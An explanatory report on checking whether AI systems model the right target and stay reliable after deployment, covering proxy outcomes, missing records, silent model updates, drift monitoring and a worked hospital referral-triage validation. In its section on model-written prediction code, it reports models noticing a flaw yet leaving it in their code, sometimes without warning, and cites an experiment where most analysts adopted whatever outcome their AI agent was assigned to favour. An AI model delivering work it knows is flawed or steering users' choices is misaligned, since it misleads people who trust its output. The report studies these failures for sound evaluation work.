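A proxy is something an organisation measures in place of what it cares about. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) recalls a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' spending as a proxy for their health needs. Its spending predictions seemed well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Even with more accurate spending predictions, a hospital that offered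 extra care to everyone above a certain score would have passed over some Black patients who were sicker than White patients it accepted.

Records can also mislead because they leave out the people an organisation turned away. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them.

Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes applied to a bank for loans. Loan officers approved the 200 who had a guarantor, such as a relative who promised to cover missed payments, and refused the other 800, but did not record who had a guarantor. Of the 200 borrowers, 10 defaulted, so a model trained on these records estimates a 5% risk of default for every low-income applicant.

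Now suppose that 25% of the 800 would have defaulted if the bank had lent to them. The true risk for the whole group is

P(default) = P(approved) × P(default | approved) + P(refused) × P(default | refused)

= 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

If the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, as in the earlier example, it breaks even at a 10% default risk. If it estimates the risk at 5%, it expects to earn $50 per loan, or $50,000 from the next 1,000 low-income applicants, so it approves them. At the true risk of 21%, it loses $110 per loan, or $110,000 in total.

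Testing the model on old loans would not reveal the error, because all of those borrowers had guarantors and 5% of them did default. The records are consistent with a true risk anywhere from 1%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 81%, if all of them would have.

The bank could narrow this range by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. A hundred such loans would lose about $15,000 on average. If 25 of the borrowers defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for this group's risk would be about 18% to 34%, well above the break-even point. The experiment could also reveal the opposite mistake, where officers had refused reliable applicants out of prejudice. The old records couldn't reveal this because they would contain no repaid loans from those applicants.

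### Outcomes that earlier decisions changed

Sometimes the organisation knows everyone's outcome, but its own decisions affected those outcomes. For example, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know the risk to the child if they don't intervene, but their records include many children they did help.

Suppose that in a group of 100 children, 50 would be the subject of another report within six months if staff did nothing. Staff investigate 80 of the children, and the support that follows cuts those children's risk to 10%. The records then show 18 new reports, 8 about these children and 10 about the other 20. A model trained on these records estimates the group's risk at 18% and ranks it below another group whose risk is 25% without any help. Staff who follow this ranking would stop investigating the children who benefit most.

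In Zhang and Coston's notation, X is what staff know about a child beforehand, Y is the recorded outcome and Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. T is 1 if staff intervened and 0 if they did not. The model has estimated E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome, when staff need E[Y(0) | X]. One solution is to train it only on children whom staff did not investigate:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

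In the example, 10 of those 20 children had another report, which gives the correct risk of 50%. This works only if some children of every kind went without an investigation, and if investigated and uninvestigated children with the same recorded details had the same underlying risk.

The loan example violates this last assumption. A bank is right to learn from approved loans when predicting defaults on approved loans, but its officers chose those borrowers using a fact missing from the records. The corresponding calculation therefore still gives 5%.

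### Do models choose the right target?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction programs. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models would account for the effects of earlier decisions. They gave the models descriptions of child-welfare, healthcare or employment data with ten sample rows, and asked for code. In healthcare, the earlier decision was whether to enrol a patient in an extra-care programme, and in employment it was whether to enrol someone in job training.

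The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome without intervention. The older set included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newer set included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Guidance in the request | Older: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% | 23% | 2% | 78% |
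| How decisions affect outcomes, in plain language | 51% | 57% | 51% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and procedure | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models solved the problem nearly every time when given an ordinary description of how decisions affect outcomes. Without one, they often mentioned the problem but left it in the code. They did this in 86 of their 150 child-welfare responses, though in 63 of those they warned that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention.

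An analyst who reads such a warning can correct the request, but analysts may not question a model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The models also seldom stated the assumptions behind the solution, which the bank in the loan example would need to know. When prompted to train only on people without the intervention, the newer models named an assumption in just 21% of their correct responses, and the older models in 2%.

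The healthcare result may be less serious than it looks. Only about 0.9% of the patients in that dataset had joined the programme, so removing them would probably barely change most predictions, though it could matter for the sickest patients. The study also did not test whether models would question using spending as a proxy for need, so a response could pass the healthcare test and still rely on that proxy.

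The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and the models may have done better on employment because they had seen research on the well-known employment dataset. Another language model graded the responses. Its assessment of the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 checks on the newer models, but nobody ran the code or studied what analysts did with it.

### What the remedies fix

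Deployers can require certain fields, have the model ask for missing facts, retrieve more documents or let the model decline to decide. These remedies mainly address gaps in individual files. They would not help the bank, because the model would still give a 5% risk even if every application were complete. Someone who knows how the officers made their decisions would have to point out the missing guarantors.

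A form can require certain fields, such as an income figure or a scan, before it can be submitted. This is easy to set up and would prevent a model from describing a scan that never arrived. However, it doesn't ensure that the income figure is correct, and staff who don't know the answer may enter a guess, which would replace an obvious gap with a hidden error. None of the experiments above tested required fields, so the case for them rests on common sense.

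Wong and colleagues let Llama 3.3 ask a simulated patient follow-up questions when laboratory results or scans were missing. On one set of cases, questions the model chose without a particular method raised its accuracy by only 1.7 points with laboratory results missing and 0.9 points with scans missing. Questions chosen with MedClarify, the researchers' system for selecting them, raised it by 11.5 and 23.7 points respectively.

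MedClarify picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. It measures uncertainty as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. Four equally likely diagnoses give H = 2. A question that divides them into two pairs reduces H to 1 whatever the answer, a gain of 1. A question that can only confirm or exclude one of them gains about 0.81 on average. MedClarify also treats related diseases as partly the same, so it favours questions that rule out a whole family of them.

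When all the main kinds of information were missing, even the unplanned questions raised accuracy by about 21 points, compared with 27 for MedClarify. Like the gatekeeper in MAI-DxO's test, the simulated patient could answer from the clinical records. The gains may be smaller with real patients, who may leave out symptoms and can't supply the result of a blood test that nobody has done.

Extra information can also make a model more likely to decide without making it much more accurate. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models diagnose, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. They gave Qwen either well-chosen or random facts. The choice of facts had a clearer effect on whether Qwen then made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right. Compared with allowing models only to decide or abstain, offering the three options prevented some wrong decisions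 but also some correct ones.

A model that can take actions needs to ask for missing information before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents stop when a request omits something essential, such as which patient it concerns. An agent fails if it silently picks a patient, or if it acts and then adds a warning.

**Retrieving documents.** A search can supply a fact that the file lacks, such as a recent court ruling. But the model may still miss the right document or use it incorrectly, as the hallucinations of the legal research tools showed. Retrieval can also bring in conflicting sources, and Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that one methodical but wrong report could then outweigh several correct ones.

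**Declining to decide.** *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to pick the correct legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 cases, the correct holding was not on the list, but most models picked one anyway. The study included ordinary LLMs and "decision models", which give a probability for each option. Among the decision models, Jev wrongly picked a holding in 30.1% of the cases without a correct one, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 60.8%. But Jev also declined to answer in 26.2% of the cases that had a correct holding, compared with 9.5% for Luna.

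Suppose a law firm has 1,000 questions, and the correct holding is missing for 100 of them. At these rates, Jev would pick a wrong holding for about 30 of the 100, and Luna for about 61. Jev would also unnecessarily decline about 236 of the other 900, and Luna about 86. Choosing Jev over Luna would therefore prevent about 31 errors but unnecessarily send a lawyer about 150 more questions. Counting only these two kinds of mistake, Jev is the better choice if an error costs the firm more than about five times as much as a lawyer's answer.

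The firm could also make a decision model decline more or less readily by changing its probability threshold for declining. The ordinary LLMs had no such setting, and each declined fewer than 8% of the questions that had a correct holding. Training models to reason may not make them better at declining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training worsened abstention by 24% on average, though the models in that study are now old.

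## What happens when the world, the users or the model change after testing?

A law firm that tests a model on last year's questions may get different results after launch, because clients may bring different problems, the law may change, and the provider may replace the model. In studies from 2025 and 2026, trading strategies lost their advantage over longer periods, models applied law that was no longer in force, and updates that raised a model's average score made it less reliable on some tasks. A deployer can detect some changes within days, but others show up only in outcomes that take months or years.

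### Five kinds of change

- The mix of cases can change. Stock markets have rising and falling years, and a strategy tested only in rising years will eventually meet a falling one.
- The outcome can become more or less common. Fraudulent claims for US unemployment benefits surged in 2020, after the government expanded the benefits during the pandemic.
- The same facts can come to have a different right answer. A German tenant can object by email to the ending of a lease since January 1, 2025, but before then an emailed objection was invalid, as Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, explain.
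- Users can change their habits. Prior and colleagues cite a survey in which the use of LLM tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.
- The model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek served ten releases in nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat", according to Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*.

A system's safety often depends on the people who check it, so changes in their habits matter. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did better during practice but worse than the others once they lost access to it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. Caseworkers might lose skills in the same way and catch fewer errors, even if the model stays the same, but the experiment did not test professionals.

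### When the outcome becomes rarer

Suppose a benefits office tests a fraud detector on claims that staff already found suspicious, 30% of which are fraudulent. It then runs the detector on all claims, 2% of which are fraudulent. In both settings, the detector flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of honest ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

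| | 30% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 270 of 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 70 of 700 | 98 of 980 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 270 of 340 (79%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

If r is the share of claims that are fraudulent, then

P(fraudulent | flagged) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r))

The model itself has not changed and still flags nine in ten fraudulent claims and one in ten honest ones. But there are now far more honest claims to flag by mistake, so most of the people it flags are innocent. Reporting only its overall accuracy would hide this, because that figure is 90% in both settings.

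Specificity might be higher on ordinary claims, because honest claims that staff found suspicious are probably harder to clear. But it would have to reach about 99.5% for 79% of the flags to be right again.

The model's probabilities also become inaccurate. If a claim had a 50% chance of being fraudulent when the fraud rate was 30%, a claim with the same evidence has only about a 5% chance when the rate is 2%. If fraud instead rises from 2% to 30%, the flags become more reliable, but the share of cleared claims that are fraudulent rises from 0.2% to 4.5%.

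### Trading strategies over longer periods

FinMem and FinAgent, two systems that use an LLM to trade stocks, first looked successful in six-month tests on five or six stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on data from 2004 to 2024. The study drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the market, because testing a strategy only on companies that survived makes it look better.

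The table compares the two systems with buying and holding stocks. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates, so higher is better. The first two columns are for randomly chosen stocks, and the last two are averages over several ways of choosing them.

| Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio in strongly rising years | Sharpe ratio in sharply falling years |
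|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both systems took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. FinAgent still earned more than buy and hold when it traded stocks that had recently risen, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. The models' training data may have covered some of these years, which would have improved their results.

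The strategies may have stopped working because markets changed, or their first results may have been lucky. The FinMem paper reported a gain of 62% from trading Tesla shares over six months in which the shares lost 20%. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the same dates, it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-4o-mini.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is return beyond what an agent earns by holding the market and broad types of stock, such as growth companies. In the median run, those holdings accounted for 78% of the return.

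Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each would not rank them reliably. The agents were better at following instructions. When a GPT-5.6 Luna agent was instructed to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30 points. Wang did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

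The review *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most agents in a test on US stocks from March to July 2025 failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy. Another review, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), cites a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% in the period after the models' training data ended. The ratios may have fallen because the training data no longer included the outcomes, rather than because the market changed.

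### Rules that change after training

Laws keep changing after a model's training data end. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German laws amended after November 1, 2024, too late to appear in the training data of the two models they tested. The table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion.

| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
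| The model's memory alone | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes in force on the relevant date | 83% | 87% |

Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have got about half of those right. Answering from memory, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question. Claude declined to answer 22 of the questions, while ChatGPT declined none and usually applied the old rule confidently.

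In the last row, a program found the date of the events in the question and gave the model only the versions of the law in force on that date. Always using the newest law would cause other errors. In one example, an auditor negligently approves a company's accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law capped damages at €1 million at the time, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law awards too much. On questions governed by an older version of a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 73% when given the law in force at the time of the events.

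Court rulings are harder to filter, because a later ruling can overrule an earlier one without changing the earlier ruling's text. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), the best models reached only about 80% accuracy, and all the models did worse on older cases.

Medical guidance changes too. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the European urology guideline recommended considering sacituzumab govitecan for one type of cancer in 2024, then removed the recommendation in 2025 after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. Giving a model the new guideline helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the updated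 evidence for 1,709 changes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%.

An incomplete answer can still be safe, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, judged 144 incomplete, 61 of which were also clinically wrong. Telling this model to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully applied the change.

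### When the provider updates or retires the model

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed that versions of ChatGPT from two different dates behaved differently. Those models have since been retired, but newer measurements show that updates still make some answers worse.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the change. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse and 11.3% became reliably better.

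The score on this test fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that reads the model's output. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so results on routine tasks would probably change less.

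The deployer's prompt also affects how much an update disrupts results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update, so a deployer has to rerun its own cases to find out.

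A deployer can often avoid updates for a while by requesting a fixed version, but providers eventually retire it. Among 22 retired models from three providers, the median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, according to Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*. They also compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement its host recommended, on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The replacement reversed 19 decisions, and approvals fell from 46% to 12%.

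The two models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference. Random variation probably explains little of it, because repeated runs of the same model rarely changed its decision. Once a model is retired, an auditor also can't rerun an old decision with one fact changed, which they may need to do for an appeal. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but not to keep the model available.

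None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. A model's behaviour can also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so test results from one may not hold on the other. Better verification is feasible, since one host, Replicate, already gives each model version an identifier calculated from its contents.

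### How decisions change later data

A system's decisions can affect who applies, what staff record and how people word their requests. Data collected later then partly reflect the system's own effects, as well as any faults already in the historical records. Mukundan and colleagues argue that monitoring should cover this feedback, but they don't measure its size. The following examples are invented.

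Suppose 200 of a housing office's 1,000 applicants do informal work, and the model refuses 80% of them and 40% of everyone else. It refuses 480 people, or 48%. Informal workers hear about the refusals, and the next year only 100 of them apply, along with 800 other people. The model now refuses 400 of 900 applicants, or about 44%. The office appears more generous, but the model treats each group as before, and the refusal rate fell only because 100 informal workers gave up on applying.

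Applicants' wording can change as well. Suppose 20% of applicants urgently need help, and 60% of these mention an eviction notice, compared with 10% of the others. Of every 100 applicants, 12 urgent and 8 non-urgent ones mention it, so 60% of those who do are urgent. If local advisers then tell everybody to call any letter from the landlord an eviction notice, and 90% of both groups mention one, only 20% of those who do are urgent. That is the same share as among all applicants, so the phrase no longer helps to identify urgent cases.

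Feedback can also make the model look more accurate. If caseworkers start accepting its recommendations without much thought, those recommendations will go into the files as the office's decisions. A later test on the files will show higher agreement between the model and the recorded decisions, even if the decisions are no better. The office can reduce this problem by having caseworkers decide a small random sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

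### Tracking inputs and outputs

A deployer can compare each week's cases with those in the original test, using measures such as the length and language of the files, the share with missing fields, and the share of each type of case. Because these figures are available immediately, the deployer can detect a change in the mix of cases before anyone knows whether the decisions were right.

The model's outputs are informative too. In the fraud example, the share of claims it flags is

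f = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), which rearranges to r = (f − 0.1) / 0.8

If the office flags 11.6% of claims instead of the 34% in its test, the calculated fraud rate is 2%. The office could therefore discover the problem in the first week, without investigating any claims. However, the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the test, so it would be wrong if the model had changed or fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

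Tracking inputs would not reveal the change in German tenancy law, because an emailed objection in 2025 looks just like one in 2024.

### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

If the inputs stay the same, a change in the outputs must come from the system. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions give for case x, such as approving it or referring it to a person. In the comparison of Llama and GPT-OSS, D was 19/50, or 38%. D doesn't show which version was right. It also doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as when both versions approve a payment but calculate different amounts, so someone has to check the content as well.

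Each case needs several runs. Xu and Wu cite a study of small models in which running each question once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. The runs should also cover different times and days. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its performance. *GardenBench* (2026) ran a set of tasks every day from July 20 to 28, 2026, and the ranking of models sometimes changed from one day to the next.

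*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that any such test has to balance false alarms against missed changes. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changed.

A much cheaper test can detect that a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for over four months and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test that repeats 100 exam questions.

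The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. It also can't show whether decisions have become worse, so a deployer would use it to decide when to rerun the fixed cases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking an update that fails such tests, which requires the old version to remain available in the meantime.

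The answers in a fixed set of cases can go out of date. If the set still marks an emailed objection as invalid, a model will pass by applying the old tenancy law and fail by applying the new one. *RADE* therefore recommends adding a fresh set of cases.

### Sampling decisions for expert review

Experts who know the current rules can catch errors that a fixed test set misses. They should review a random sample that includes routine and high-confidence decisions, because reviewing only complaints would miss errors that nobody noticed. They should also reach their own view before seeing the model's.

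The sample has to be fairly large. With the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% requires reviewing about 430 decisions before the change and 430 after it. An office that reviews 20 decisions a week would need five months to collect the second group. Experts also disagree. For 12% of answers, the two clinicians in the study by Zeng and colleagues initially disagreed about whether the model had fully applied the new guidance.

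### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they often arrive late. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and learns after 12 months whether each borrower has defaulted. As in the earlier example, it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default. At the usual default rate of 5%, it earns an average of $50 per loan. It investigates if 11 or more of a month's 100 loans default, which would happen only about once in seven years at the usual rate.

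On January 1, an economic downturn raises the default rate for new loans to 15%, so the lender now loses an average of $50 per loan. The outcomes of January's loans are not complete until the end of the following January. Those outcomes have a 90% chance of triggering the alarm, but by then the lender has made 1,300 loans at the new default rate, with an expected loss of $65,000. If it learned the outcomes after one month instead of 12, it would have made only 200 such loans, with an expected loss of $10,000.

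A smaller change takes even longer to detect. If the default rate rose to 8%, each month's loans would have about an 18% chance of triggering the alarm, and the alarm would come about 18 months after the change on average. The lender could get an earlier warning by tracking missed payments in the first two months, if these have predicted defaults well in the past.

Some outcomes are known quickly but vary too much to be useful. An investor knows a portfolio's return every day, but Wang found that after about a year of trading, the 95% confidence interval for an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the trading time, so narrowing it to 1 would take about 15 years.

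An alarm also helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it, and the system may have changed by the time it goes off. If an alarm takes 18 months to go off and a model stays in service for about 16, the provider may already have retired the model that approved the loans.

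## What should a deployer check before relying on the system?

A deployer should start with the checks that need few resources and could end the project early, before moving on to those that need staff time and live cases. One example is a hypothetical hospital that receives 200 referral letters a day from family doctors. About four of them (2%) concern patients who need urgent care. Nurses read every letter, on average two days after it arrives. They mistakenly put about 2% of the urgent patients on the routine waiting list, where people wait about 60 days.

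The hospital wants a language model to read each letter on arrival and estimate the chance that it is urgent. A nurse would read the letters the model flags, and the rest would go onto the routine list without anyone reading them.

### State the decision and the claims

The hospital should first write down what the model will decide, who can change the decision and how well the present arrangement works. Overall accuracy would be a poor standard, since a model that called every letter routine would be right 98% of the time. The plan depends on three more specific claims:

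- The model fails to flag fewer than 1% of urgent letters.
- The model and the nurses together miss no more urgent patients than the nurses miss now.
- Urgent patients see a specialist sooner.

If the system also summarized each letter for the specialist, the deployer would need separate evidence that the summaries were reliable. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits. In that evaluation, 42% of the summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential harm was low.

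Two specialists should then independently mark the same hundred or so letters, including extra urgent ones, as urgent or routine. If they often disagree, the hospital has to define "urgent" more clearly before it tests the system.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions record this reasoning in a Validity Case, a written argument that ties each claim to its evidence, the use it permits and the remedy if it fails. The institution explains what each claim means, whose outcomes are missing from the data, what else could explain the results, and why evidence from elsewhere applies to its own cases. It also names the people who must answer a challenge and those who can suspend the system.

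The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do in general, and the deployer has to justify using it in their own setting. An assessor judges whether the evidence supports the claim, ideally against standards set before testing. The assessor can reach four findings, shown here with examples from the hospital.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | Specialists disagree about what "urgent" means |
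| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on the claim | The model missed nothing, but the test had only 50 urgent letters |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The model works on typed letters but not on handwritten ones |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | The model has stopped reading attachments |

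Checks can support some claims about a system and not others. The employer in the earlier example, which treats a short predicted stay as low diligence, would have to stop describing it that way, including in the reasons it gives applicants. Before rejecting low scorers automatically, it would also need evidence about all applicants, not only those it had hired.

The Validity Case is a proposal, and its designers say its effectiveness still needs testing. They also warn that filling in the template does not by itself provide assurance.

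### Test on the deployer's own recent cases

The hospital can test the model on all 15,000 letters from a 75-day period that ended a few months ago. Its records now show which patients needed urgent care, including most of those the nurses missed. The model should get each letter as it arrived, with crooked scans, abbreviations and missing attachments, but without anything staff added later, such as the nurse's decision.

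About 300 of these letters are urgent, and this number determines how much the test can show. If the model misses a share m of urgent letters, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small. With no misses in 100 urgent letters, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the deployer would need 300 urgent letters without a miss, which takes 75 days at four a day. The 14,700 routine letters don't help, because they can only be used to measure false alarms.

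By the same rule, the overall result is weak evidence about small groups. If 10% of the urgent patients need an interpreter, the test includes only 30 of them, and even if the system missed none, its miss rate for this group could still be as high as 10%. Collecting 300 such patients would take 750 days, so the hospital would have to pool its letters with other hospitals' or keep a nurse reading every letter for this group.

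A developer's results can help the hospital choose which systems to test, especially if the developer reports them for each case rather than as an average.

An ordinary program can score this test, since each letter is either urgent or not. Free text is harder to score, so deployers may want to use a second language model to grade it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used this approach. Where researchers compared the model grader with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Model graders can also favour longer answers or answers from related models. Before the deployer trusts the grader, experts should therefore grade a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer.

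The model passes this stage if it can flag all 300 urgent letters without flagging more letters a day than the nurses can read, say 50. If it can't, the hospital should look at what the missed letters have in common. It may be able to exclude one type, such as handwritten letters, and retest, but otherwise it should not proceed.

### Repeat the runs and vary the wording

A language model can give different estimates for the same letter on different runs. Suppose 20 of the 300 urgent letters each have a 10% chance of getting a very low estimate on any run. Running every letter once would produce about two of these low estimates on average, but there is a 12% chance it would produce none. Running every letter five times would produce about ten and almost certainly reveal the problem.

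However, repeated runs do not add cases. Five runs on the same 300 letters give 1,500 estimates, but the upper bound remains 3/300, not 3/1,500, because the runs cover the same patients.

The hospital should also reword its prompt, make some letters sound calmer or more anxious, and remove an attachment from others. No urgent letter should get a very low estimate in any version, unless the change removed the evidence of urgency. In that case the model should report that something is missing.

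If the estimates are unstable, the hospital could run the model three times on each letter and use the highest estimate. If a single run has a 10% chance of missing a letter, three independent runs have a 0.1% chance of all missing it. The extra runs also increase the cost and the number of false alarms.

### Set the cut-off from real costs

The hospital now has to choose a cut-off, the estimated risk at which the model flags a letter. It can count the errors each cut-off would have produced on its own letters. The results in the table are invented, and each false alarm counts as 1.

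| Flag a letter if the estimated risk is at least | Urgent letters missed, of 300 | False alarms, of 14,700 | Total cost if a miss counts as 50 | Total cost if a miss counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 294 | 1,044 | 15,294 |
| 3% | 3 | 735 | 885 | 3,735 |
| 1% | 0 | 2,940 | 2,940 | 2,940 |

Moving the cut-off from 3% to 1% prevents three misses and adds 2,205 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 735 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm takes about five minutes of a nurse's time, so preventing one miss means reading 735 more letters, which takes about 61 hours. The hospital might well accept that to keep one urgent patient from waiting two months. It would judge the change differently if every false alarm led to a scan or took an appointment from someone else.

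At the 1% cut-off, the model flags about 43 letters a day. Reading them takes under four hours, compared with almost 17 hours for all 200.

If every cut-off the hospital could feasibly use misses too many patients, the model isn't accurate enough for this use. A good result is still provisional, because the hospital chose the cut-off using the same letters it used to count the misses.

### Test with the people who will use it

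The hospital could now miss an urgent patient in two ways. The model may fail to flag the letter, or the nurse who reads a flagged letter may judge it routine. If the model misses 0.5% of urgent letters and the nurses misjudge 2% of the rest, as they do now, the combined miss rate is

1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.5%

This is worse than the present 2%, even though the model alone is four times as good as the nurses. The plan is as safe as the current system only if nurses judge flagged letters better than they now judge all letters. They might, because they would have 43 letters to read instead of 200. But about nine in ten flagged letters are false alarms, so nurses may get used to dismissing flagged letters.

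To find out, the hospital could give 20 nurses 165 flagged letters each, about two days' reading, with 15 urgent letters among them. If the nurses recognise the urgent letters in all 300 readings of them, they probably miss fewer than about 1% of urgent flagged letters. This bound is a little optimistic, because one difficult letter could mislead several nurses. The hospital could also show the model's written reasons to a randomly chosen half of the nurses, to test whether the reasons help or mislead them.

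If the nurses dismiss urgent letters, the hospital could require a second nurse to agree before a flagged letter goes onto the routine list, and then repeat the test. The hospital should not count human review as a safeguard until the reviewers pass.

### Run the system silently

In silent running, the system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. For 75 days, the model processes each letter as it arrives while the nurses work as before. This tests the chosen cut-off on about 300 new urgent letters. It also reveals practical faults that testing on old files can't, such as failed uploads, slow responses and outages.

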